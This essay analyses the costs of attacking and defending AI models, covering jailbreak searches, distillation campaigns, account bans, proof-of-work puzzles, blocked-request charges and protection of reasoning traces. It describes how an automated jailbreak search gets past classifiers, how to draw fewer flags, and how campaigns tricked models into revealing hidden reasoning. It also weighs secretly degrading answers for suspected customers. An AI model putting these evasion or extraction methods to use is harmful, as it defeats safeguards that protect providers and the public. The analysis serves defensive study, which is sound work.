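The automated search by Davies and colleagues against Anthropic's classifiers took 660,000 queries and cost $330, so *c* was $0.0005. They paid nothing else for access because their accounts were exempt from bans. We can estimate what bans would have added by assuming that the classifiers flagged half the queries, that Anthropic banned each account after ten flags, and that a new account cost $1. *Rewriting the Budget* describes a social media site that suspends accounts after about five to ten violations, so ten flags is at the lenient end of that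 range. The $1 price is between the 10 cents for a British phone verification and the $30 for a black-market identity.

On these assumptions, the search would use up 33,000 accounts:

$$660{,}000\times\$0.0005+\frac{660{,}000\times 0.5}{10}\times\$1=\$330+\$33{,}000$$

Bans would make up 99% of the bill.

The bill for a distillation campaign is very different, with most of the money probably going to queries rather than accounts. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges and 24,000 accounts in the campaigns it disclosed in February 2026. Assuming each exchange cost 2 cents and each account $1, the distillers would have paid $320,000 for queries and $24,000 for accounts. Accounts would then make up 7% of the bill, even if Anthropic eventually banned every one of them.

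Bans account for most of an attacker's bill when safeguards flag the attack often, while prices account for most of it when the attack looks like ordinary use. Doubling prices would add $330 to the cost of the jailbreak search and double what every honest customer pays. Banning accounts after five flags instead of ten would add $33,000 and harm only the honest customers who are falsely flagged. For the distillation campaign, doubling prices would add $320,000, while halving the number of exchanges per account would add only $24,000.

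### Changing the assumptions

The table changes one value at a time. The 90% discount is the largest Qian found among Chinese resellers. Seventy exchanges is roughly the number one of Alibaba's accounts would have completed in two hours at the campaign's peak.

| Attack | Value changed | Queries | Accounts | Accounts' share of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak search | none | $330 | $33,000 | 99% |
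| Jailbreak search | accounts cost 10 cents | $330 | $3,300 | 91% |
| Jailbreak search | accounts cost $30 | $330 | $990,000 | almost 100% |
| Jailbreak search | 0.5% of queries flagged | $330 | $330 | 50% |
| Jailbreak search | queries cost 4.4 cents | $29,040 | $33,000 | 53% |
| Distillation | none | $320,000 | $24,000 | 7% |
| Distillation | accounts cost $30 | $320,000 | $720,000 | 69% |
| Distillation | 90% discount on queries | $32,000 | $24,000 | 43% |
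| Distillation | ban after 70 exchanges | $320,000 | $229,000 | 42% |
| Distillation | queries cost 50 cents | $8 million | $24,000 | 0.3% |

In the jailbreak search, bans cost the attacker more than queries do unless the classifiers flag fewer than one query in 200 or queries are much more expensive. The result for distillation depends more on the account price. Accounts become the larger part of the bill once each costs more than about $13, so strict identity checks could make bans the main expense for distillers too.

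The figure of 2 cents per exchange is probably too low. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, supposes that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would put the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns at 150 to 400 billion tokens in total. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those prices, an exchange would cost between 4 cents (10,000 tokens, all input) and 50 cents (25,000 tokens, all output). The 16 million exchanges would then cost $640,000 to $8 million before any reseller's discount, and the accounts would be an even smaller share of the attacker's bill.

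An attacker could lower this bill by drawing fewer flags. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned an image attack so that it drew 54% fewer flags while making 38% more queries. If the jailbreak search could be changed as much, the bill would fall from $33,330 to about $15,600. Their less efficient redesign multiplied queries by at least 350. With that one, the attacker would save about $15,000 on accounts but spend an extra $115,000 on queries, so even a very low price per query discourages avoiding flags this way.

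### Making users pay in computation

A provider can't easily raise *c* for attackers alone if everybody pays the same price per token. Dziedzic and colleagues tried to get around this by making users' computers solve a puzzle. The puzzle uses a hash function, which scrambles any input into a fixed-length number. The server sends a random string, and the user's computer must find something to add to it so that the hash starts with enough zeros. The computer can only do this by guessing, and each additional zero doubles the number of guesses needed on average. Finding a hash that starts with 20 binary zeros takes about a million guesses and usually less than a second, while 28 zeros can take several minutes. The server can check a solution with a single calculation.

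The number of zeros depends on how much the user's queries have revealed so far. To measure this, the researchers split the model's training data among many smaller models (250 for a classifier of handwritten digits) and had them vote on each query. An answer reveals little about any one piece of training data when nearly all the models agree, and more when they disagree. The server compares each user's total with what an honest user would have revealed in the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the gap.

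The table shows how long it took to query the digit classifier with and without the puzzles, and how accurate a copy trained on the answers was.

| Images sent | Queries | Without puzzles | With puzzles | Accuracy of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits, from an honest user | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | 98.4% |
| Ordinary digits, from an efficient attacker | 8,000 | 59 seconds | 67 seconds | 99.5% |
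| Unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours | 98.7% |
| Computer-generated images | 2 million | 4 hours | 77 hours | 95.2% |

Honest users waited 14% longer, well under the researchers' limit of twice the original time. Copying the model with unrelated photographs took almost 290 times as long. But an attacker who used ordinary digits also waited only 14% longer and made the best copy. The puzzles mainly slow down unusual queries, so someone who can get realistic ones is barely delayed. Chinese developers that forward their own customers' requests to Claude are in the same position as this attacker.

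Even a 290-fold increase may not cost an attacker much. Assuming a rented processor costs 5 cents an hour, 5.9 hours of puzzles cost about 30 cents. A provider could set harder puzzles, but honest users would also wait longer, and a well-funded attacker can rent more processors to solve many puzzles at once.

The scheme also keeps a separate total for each account, so an attacker can return to easy puzzles by opening a new account. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting each puzzle's difficulty from the current query alone, which would require the same work however many accounts an attacker used, but they leave testing this to future work.

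### Why flat subscriptions weaken prices

A provider can afford to charge a flat fee because most subscribers use much less than their cap allows. Suppose a $200 plan allows 20,000 queries a month. Someone who sends 1,000 pays 20 cents per query, while a distiller who sends all 20,000 pays 1 cent.

According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them. Sharing helps because a team working in shifts can use a full allowance, which one person rarely does.

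In the cost model, a flat subscription reduces *c* to zero and raises *a* to the subscription fee, so the bill depends on how long each account lasts. At full use, 16 million queries would take 800 of these subscriptions for a month and cost $160,000, half as much as at 2 cents a query. If each account lasted only 670 queries, as in the February campaigns, the distillers would need 24,000 subscriptions and pay $4.8 million. Subscriptions cost less than paying per query only if each account lasts more than 10,000 queries. A provider that sells subscriptions therefore has more reason to ban distillers quickly, since each early ban costs the distiller most of a month's fee.

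A provider can also stop subscribers from using automated tools at the flat rate. *Third-Party Billing Wall, Coefficient Bio & Two API Deadlines* (2026), an online news digest, reports that on April 4, 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans' allowances in OpenClaw, a popular outside program for running Claude. Those users now pay for what they use, and Anthropic planned to extend the rule to all such programs. Boris Cherny, who leads the company's coding tool, Claude Code, said the subscriptions weren't built for the way people used these programs. He was describing heavy use in general, but the rule also makes scripted distillation more expensive.

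It doesn't affect distillers who use Anthropic's own software. The three agencies say MiniMax collected training data through Claude Code, which subscriptions still cover. A provider could charge for every query there too, but ordinary programmers would then lose the predictable monthly bill that attracts them to a subscription.

### Charges for blocked requests

Around the start of June 2026, Anthropic stopped charging API customers for requests that it refused before Claude had written anything. An attacker could then test what the classifiers would block without paying for failed attempts, although each one still counted against the account's rate limit. On September 24, Anthropic started charging again for three kinds of blocked request.

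According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the company currently charges for a request it blocks before any output if the classifier flags it as one that could enable biological harm, help build a competing AI model or make Claude reveal its reasoning. It doesn't charge for such a request if it blocks it as a cybersecurity risk or under its general rules on harm. If a classifier interrupts an answer partway, the customer pays for the input and the part already written, whatever the subject.

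Anthropic says it charges in order to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It says it does so only in categories where it measures a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The list of categories may change as Anthropic retests its classifiers.

These charges would hardly affect the jailbreak search. If blocked queries cost as much as the others, they accounted for half of the $330, so charging for them adds $165. Banning an account after ten flags adds 10 cents to the cost of each flagged query, which is 200 times the query's price.

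The charges matter more for distillers who try to extract reasoning from long conversations. A blocked request has no output, so the customer pays only for the input, but the input may include an entire coding session. At Opus 5.5's price, a blocked request with 100,000 input tokens would cost 40 cents, before any discount for text the system has already processed. One company used 12,000 requests to test extraction techniques. If each had been this long and Anthropic had blocked them all, the company would have paid $4,800. That is a small sum for an AI developer, but it would discourage some individuals.

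Honest customers also pay for blocked requests, since Anthropic acknowledges that useful biology research and harmless machine-learning work can trigger the classifiers. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the charges add at most about $1 to a $1,000 bill if blocked requests cost no more than average. But false flags fall mostly on a few customers. A biology company with a tenth of its requests blocked would pay for the input to each blocked request, then pay again when another model answered it. Anthropic refunds only the extra cost of having the second model process the conversation afresh.

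A badly worded template can also be expensive. Anthropic's documentation warns that asking Claude to write out its reasoning in a set format may count as an attempt to extract that reasoning. A developer who left such an instruction in an automated program could pay for thousands of blocked requests before noticing. Unlike a biologist, this developer can avoid the charges by changing the prompt, and the response names the category that triggered the refusal.

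A Google customer made a similar objection on the company's developer forum, in a post titled *Issue*. According to the post, Google charged nothing for unsafe requests that Gemini 3 Pro blocked, but it charges for both the reasoning and the refusal that Gemini 3.1 Pro produces. The customer complained about paying for an answer with no value and about the lack of a label showing that a safeguard had caused it.

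Charging for blocked requests also gives a provider a poor incentive, because it earns money when its classifier wrongly blocks a request. Anthropic's limit on false positives reduces this problem, but customers have to trust the company's own measurements.

### Stricter limits and more precise bans

Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, which also adds to a distiller's bill. If each account gets a tenth of its former allowance, the distiller needs ten times as many accounts to keep the same pace. A limit is less severe than a ban, so a provider can apply it on weaker evidence, and a customer who triggers it by mistake can keep working while the provider investigates.

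On Anthropic's latest models, only the account that produced a piece of encrypted reasoning, or an account linked to it, can use that reasoning in a later request. Anthropic says this makes it harder for distillers to move collected conversations to a new account after a ban. A banned distiller who had planned to extract the reasoning later would lose it, as well as the money spent on the account.

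Banning a business because one of its users is an attacker can hurt thousands of other people. Since October 20, businesses that build on Claude or resell access to it have been able to tell Anthropic which of their customers sent each request. Anthropic can then restrict that customer without restricting the rest of the business. This should let Anthropic act sooner against an attacker who hides among the users of a legitimate app. It won't help with a reseller that wants to protect distillers, because the reseller decides what to report.

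### What the attacker gets for the money

A higher bill deters an attacker only if it exceeds what success is worth to them. The hypothetical attacker from earlier, who values a harmful answer at $1,000, would gladly pay $330 for a jailbreak. At $33,330, they would need to want 34 such answers, or share the cost with other people. If the jailbreak were universal and eventually produced 50,000 answers, the search would cost only 67 cents per answer. Bans therefore deter someone with a single goal much more than a group that plans to sell or share what it finds. (These figures leave out the cost of labor.)

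Distillers can gain far more. Anthropic says illicit distillation lets companies imitate the most advanced models in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost, of developing them. Lambert points out that it also gives Chinese companies a substitute for computing power. Some have more money than they can spend on chips, because chips are scarce and the US restricts exports. Paying for Claude's answers is easier for them than smuggling in tens of thousands of processors, and they can pay as they go instead of committing to a large data center. Such a company may keep buying even if the price rises well above what the same computation would cost an American competitor.

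Price increases also have a limited effect because distillers need less data for the next small improvement than for a perfect copy. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, assume that the quality of a copy trained on *n* tokens is

$$g(n)=q_{\max}-\frac{k_d}{n^t}$$

where *q* with the subscript "max" is the best quality a copy can reach, *k* with the subscript *d* measures how inefficiently the student learns, and *t* is between 0 and 1. As a simplification of their model, suppose a copy earns *W* for each unit of quality and a token costs *p*. The distiller should stop buying when another token adds less revenue than it costs, which happens at

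$$n=\left(\frac{W k_d\,t}{p}\right)^{1/(1+t)}$$

With *t* = 0.5, doubling the price leads the distiller to buy 37% fewer tokens but spend 26% more. The copy's shortfall from its best possible quality grows by only 26%.

In the full model of Sen and colleagues, a price increase can lead to more distillation. The distiller competes with the provider for the same customers, so its copy becomes easier to sell when the provider charges more. Suppose users' valuations of a given amount of use of the provider's model are spread evenly from $0 to $1, and each user values the copy at 80% as much. If the provider charges 5 cents and the distiller 2 cents, 12.5% of users choose the copy. If both double their prices, 25% do. The distiller's revenue quadruples while the cost of the same number of training tokens only doubles, so it can afford to buy more tokens and improve the copy.

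This reverses once the provider's price is high enough. The copier can then attract customers to a worse model by charging less, and has less reason to pay for expensive tokens. Sen and colleagues prove that this turning point exists when users' willingness to pay for quality is spread evenly, as in the example, but they don't estimate where it lies for any real company. Meanwhile, competition is pushing prices down. Opus 5.5 costs 20% less than Opus 5, and Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than Fable 5.1.

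Penalties work better in their model. If the chance of getting caught rises with the amount of distillation, a large enough finite penalty will always stop it completely, whatever the provider charges. But an account ban is a very small penalty. If a company expected $10 million in profit from a copy and had a 50% chance of getting caught, the penalty would need to exceed $20 million. Losing 24,000 accounts at $1 each would cost the company $24,000. A penalty that large would probably have to come from a court or a government.

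Stopping distillation this way can also hurt customers, because a provider without competitors can charge monopoly prices. Sen and colleagues therefore consider a provider that distills its own model and sells the result cheaply. This reduces what a copier can earn, and customers still get a low-priced model. The strategy makes sense only if the provider can produce and run the smaller model cheaply enough, and it would not discourage someone who wants a copy for their own use.

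### The revenue a provider gives up

许 reports that Anthropic gave up trillions of tokens of paid traffic by refusing distillers. At Opus 5.5's list prices, each trillion would bring in $4 million if it were all input and $20 million if it were all output. Text that the system has already processed costs less, so the true figure could be lower. Alibaba's campaign of 151 million exchanges alone would have been worth about $6 million to $75 million if its exchanges were as long as Lambert assumed for the earlier campaigns.

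Lost revenue overstates the loss in profit, because the provider also avoids the cost of answering. A provider short of computing power can sell the same capacity to somebody else and may lose almost nothing. It loses nothing on accounts that pay with stolen cards, since the cardholders' banks usually reclaim the money.

Providers still have a strong incentive to tolerate distillers. Sen and colleagues count a distiller's payments as part of the provider's income, alongside revenue from ordinary users. Those payments arrive immediately, while customers may not leave for the copied model for months, and some of those who do will be leaving a different provider. Anthropic says that defenses are expensive and that doing nothing is often easier. A smaller provider that needs the sales, or one whose model few competitors want to copy, has even less reason to turn distillers away.

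## Making each answer less useful for copying

A provider can also reduce what a distiller gains from each query without changing the query budget. Cutting the number of answers useful for distillation to a tenth hinders the distiller as much as cutting the budget to a tenth, but honest customers can still send as many queries as before. AI companies make answers less useful to distillers mainly by hiding their models' reasoning. Researchers have also designed ways to alter a model's text so that people can still use it but models trained on it learn little.

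### What a reasoning trace is worth

A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it gives a short answer to a hard problem. This reasoning trace gives a student model the steps to imitate as well as the result. The Frontier Model Forum considers the copying of reasoning traces one of the most urgent forms of illicit distillation.

Anthropic compared student models trained on full and summarized reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8. According to 许, the student trained on full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and the student trained on summarized traces scored 71.8%, a difference of about 43 problems.

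This shows that full traces teach more than summaries, at least for programming. It doesn't show how many more queries a distiller with only summaries would need to catch up, because Anthropic varied the kind of data but not the amount. That depends on how the student's score rises with the number of examples. Suppose the share of unsolved problems falls in proportion to *n*^(−*b*), where *n* is the number of examples. The distiller would need about 3.4 times as many summarized answers to reach 80.4% if *b* were 0.3, and 38 times as many if *b* were 0.1. If students trained on summaries stop improving before they reach 80.4%, no number of queries would be enough.

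More data can even make the student worse. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that researchers have seen many cases where a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly had this effect.

Anthropic's comparison also suggests that hiding traces has a limited effect if customers can still read summaries. Even perfect protection of the full traces would have lowered this student's score by only 8.6 percentage points, to 71.8%. We can't tell from the two scores how much of that 71.8% came from learning from Claude, since the student may already have been good at programming.

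OpenAI got a similar result when it trained student models on coding and defensive security work, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). Students trained on exact reasoning traces outperformed those trained on high-level summaries, even after some reinforcement learning.

### How Anthropic protects Claude's reasoning

Distillers try to make Claude repeat its hidden reasoning where they can read it. Anthropic limits which accounts and which models can use a piece of reasoning after Claude has written it. It also uses a two-stage classifier to detect and block extraction attempts, and imposes charges and stricter limits on accounts that keep trying.

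The classifier's false-positive rate is reportedly below 0.1%, close to that of Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons. This means that the classifier rarely affects honest customers, but it doesn't show how many distillers the classifier catches, since a classifier that never blocked anything would have a false-positive rate of zero. Anthropic acknowledges that some developers had to update their software to work with the other protections.

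The best evidence that the protections work is that distillers now harvest around 90% to 99% less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a narrower description of what fell, "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". If distillers are sending as many queries as before, each query now yields between a tenth and a hundredth as much reasoning on average. If the part of a student's error that comes from having too little data is proportional to *n*^(−*b*), where *n* is the amount of data, this loss would multiply that part by 2 to 4 with *b* = 0.3, but would raise it by only 26% to 58% with *b* = 0.1.

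Anthropic made this measurement itself and calls the evidence early. The company can count only the extraction it detects, so a new method that evaded its classifiers would make the drop look larger than it was. Some distillers may also have moved to other models, which would lower the count without making any query less useful.

The figure doesn't cover several kinds of distillation. A distiller can train on Claude's finished code, or on records of how it uses tools, without seeing any hidden reasoning. Others use Claude to grade their own model's work, and a grade can be a single number. Distillers may also be able to train a separate model to expand summaries into detailed reasoning. Those who can no longer get traces have good reason to try all of these, so the data they collect in the coming months will test the new defenses better than the first weeks did.

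### OpenAI's case

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a campaign to extract protected reasoning, the internal record of a model working through a task, from OpenAI's models. OpenAI warns that this record can contain information withheld from the final answer. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning in text they could read, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases.

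The campaign began on July 1 at a low level. On July 24 and 25, more than 4,000 users made 16,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Reasoning Extraction Campaign Linked to Moonshot AI Associates* (2026). OpenAI later found related prompts from more than 15,000 users and says it had fully disrupted the campaign by July 28.

The attempts on those two days averaged about four per user. No rate limit that ordinary customers would accept could have stopped accounts that each sent so few. OpenAI could recognize the campaign because the requests followed a similar pattern and asked for something honest customers seldom want.

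OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company, citing security reasons, offered no technical evidence for this. OpenAI also said it was unclear whether all the activity was related, so the 15,000 users may not have belonged to one operation.

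OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its signup controls and expanded its network monitoring. It also fixed the flaw the operators exploited and added checks that run while an answer is being sent and hold it back if it might expose reasoning. OpenAI said other companies' models had the same vulnerability and shared what it had learned with industry groups. Outside researchers had reported a similar problem in August.

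In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported that, in internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), an automatically generated news summary, adds a rate for reasoning from the current request and says that OpenAI used six attack models. The last two columns below show these rates as the average number of tries per success.

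| Reasoning sought | Success before | Success after | Tries per success before | Tries per success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | 1.9 | 500 |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 111 |

A distiller will use whichever route is easier. The easier route took 1.9 tries before and takes 111 now, so extraction takes about 60 times as many queries. The first row alone would suggest 270 times.

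This makes bans more expensive for a distiller. Suppose someone wants 800,000 traces, the number DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models. At the old success rate of 54%, they need about 1.5 million queries, including about 680,000 failures. At the new rate of 0.9%, they need 89 million, including 88 million failures. If OpenAI flagged every failure and closed each account at its tenth flag, the distiller would lose about 68,000 accounts at the old rate and 8.8 million at the new one. Bans add little to the cost of ordinary distillation because its queries draw few flags, but someone who has to extract hidden reasoning by trial and error draws flags as often as someone searching for a jailbreak.

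These calculations assume that real distillers do no better than OpenAI's test attacks. Distillers may find a method that OpenAI didn't test, or concentrate on the kinds of request where the model leaks most. They can also give up on the reasoning and go back to collecting ordinary answers.

O'Shei objects that hiding reasoning hurts the customers who pay for it. When a model works for hours on its own, the first sign that it has stopped following instructions is often in its reasoning. A customer who can't read that reasoning may notice only after the model has deleted something. A summary may be enough to catch the problem, but the customer has to trust that the summary includes the important part.

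### Altering text so that students learn less

A provider who wants customers to see a full trace could make the trace itself harder to learn from. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this while the model is writing. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Antidistillation sampling shifts the probabilities toward tokens that would harm a student trained on them:

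$$x \sim \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{\log p_T(x)}{\tau}+\lambda\,\Delta(x)\right)$$

*p* with subscript *T* is the teacher's own probability for token *x*, τ sets how random the choice of token is, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Δ(*x*) estimates how much a student's error on some task would rise if it trained on *x*, and λ sets how much weight this estimate gets.

Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 60% and 40% to two possible next tokens. With τ = 1, if λΔ is −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second, the probabilities become 36% and 64%. Both tokens were plausible continuations, so the text may still read well, but the teacher now usually picks the token that is worse for a student to train on.

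The provider doesn't know which student the distiller will train, so it uses a model of its own as a stand-in, called a proxy. Training the proxy on every possible token to see what happens would take far too long. Savani and colleagues instead make one copy of the proxy and change its weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at the task. They then compare the two:

$$\Delta(x)\approx\frac{\log p_{\text{worse}}(x)-\log p_{\text{proxy}}(x)}{\epsilon}$$

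where ε is the size of the change. If the worse copy gives a token a higher probability than the original proxy does, training on that token would pull the proxy toward the worse copy. The method needs two runs of the proxy for each token the teacher writes. That is a lot of extra computing if the proxy is almost as large as the teacher, but not much next to a large commercial model.

Savani and colleagues used a teacher with 7 billion parameters and a student from a different family than the proxy, and tested both on mathematics problems. They could make distillation push the student's accuracy below its starting level while the teacher still answered 70% of problems correctly. When they only made the teacher's choices more random, its accuracy had to fall to 20% to harm the student as much. Honest users still get less accurate answers under the first method, because raising λ moves the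 teacher further from the tokens it would otherwise have chosen. Customers who pay for the best available model may not accept even a small loss of accuracy.

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this loss by rewriting the reasoning after the teacher has produced it. They use either instructions or a mathematical search for changes that harm the student. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the student's score fell to about 10%, close to random guessing. Replacing single tokens had much less effect, perhaps because the researchers changed only 30. They aim to preserve the teacher's performance, but someone who reads the reasoning to check an answer also needs the reasoning to be sound. Rewriting can also put a watermark in the text, which would help a provider prove later that a student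 had trained on it.

A distiller may be able to repair the damage with reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined *Antidistillation Sampling* and similar methods, testing the sampling method at three strengths on a student with half a billion parameters. It found that the protection doesn't survive this further training. The training requires no more queries to the teacher, so a query limit can't prevent it. It does require computing power, which Chinese developers have less of, so the defense may still hinder them. All these experiments used small models, and the results may not carry over to a student as capable as the ones large distillers train.

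### Worse answers for suspected distillers

If altering text makes it worse for everyone, a provider could alter it only for customers it suspects of distillation. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation attempts to reduce the benefit of these campaigns.

Unlike a ban, altering answers doesn't alert the distiller at once, so its systems have no reason to switch to another route. The distiller keeps paying for queries and may discover the problem only after an expensive training run. But according to the same advisory, the companies also run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Slightly misleading explanations are much harder to spot than altered code, which is easy to discard if it fails its tests.

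Customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers, without knowing it. Suppose one query in a thousand belongs to a distillation campaign, and a classifier catches 90% of those with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Out of a million queries, the provider would alter its answers to 900 from distillers and 999 from honest customers. An honest customer whose request is blocked can rephrase it, complain or use another model, but one who gets a subtly altered answer may put faulty code into a product or rely on bad advice.

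If the alterations affected 0.1% of honest queries and lowered accuracy on those queries by 10 percentage points, average accuracy would fall by only 0.01 points. But if the provider judges whole accounts, a few customers would get worse answers every time. Companies that run many benchmark tests are likely to be among them, because their queries resemble a distiller's. They might then publish misleading results about the model.

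Altered answers can also reach people who have no account with the provider, such as a reseller's other customers. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic accused Moonshot of forwarding its users' requests to Claude and showing them Claude's answers. If Anthropic had altered those answers, people who had never chosen to use Claude would have received them.

Anthropic set a stricter standard in February, when it said it was developing safeguards that would make outputs less useful for distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". Hiding reasoning from everyone comes closer to meeting that standard than secretly changing answers, because customers at least know the reasoning is hidden. A provider that alters answers could limit the harm by changing only the reasoning it displays, and only for accounts where many queries give strong evidence of distillation, though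 with evidence that strong it could usually ban the account instead.

### Why a jailbreak search is unaffected

None of these defenses stops a jailbreak search, because the attacker wants to use the answer, not train a model on it. Antidistillation sampling tries to keep the answer correct, and trace rewriting changes only the reasoning before it. A successful jailbreak would therefore yield instructions about as useful as before, and each try would be just as likely to succeed.

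Protecting the reasoning closes off one source of harmful information. The researchers who reported the vulnerability in August found that hidden reasoning can contain hazardous details even when the model refuses in its visible answer, according to The Hacker News. An attacker who could read the reasoning might get the information they wanted despite the refusal. They might also learn which part of the request triggered the refusal, which would help them choose their next attempt.

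Giving every refusal the same wording, with no reason, also removes some of the feedback that lets a guided search succeed in so few queries, because a judge model can't rank the refusals by how close they came to success. The search can still get feedback from vague or partial answers. Best-of-N sampling wouldn't be affected, because it doesn't use the content of failed answers. The automated search by Davies and colleagues used only whether the classifier had flagged each query, so hiding the reasons would not have added to its 660,000 queries.

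Explaining why a request was blocked often helps honest customers more than attackers. A developer with a badly worded template learns what to fix when told that the biology safeguard was triggered, while someone seeking help with a biological weapon learns almost nothing from the same message.
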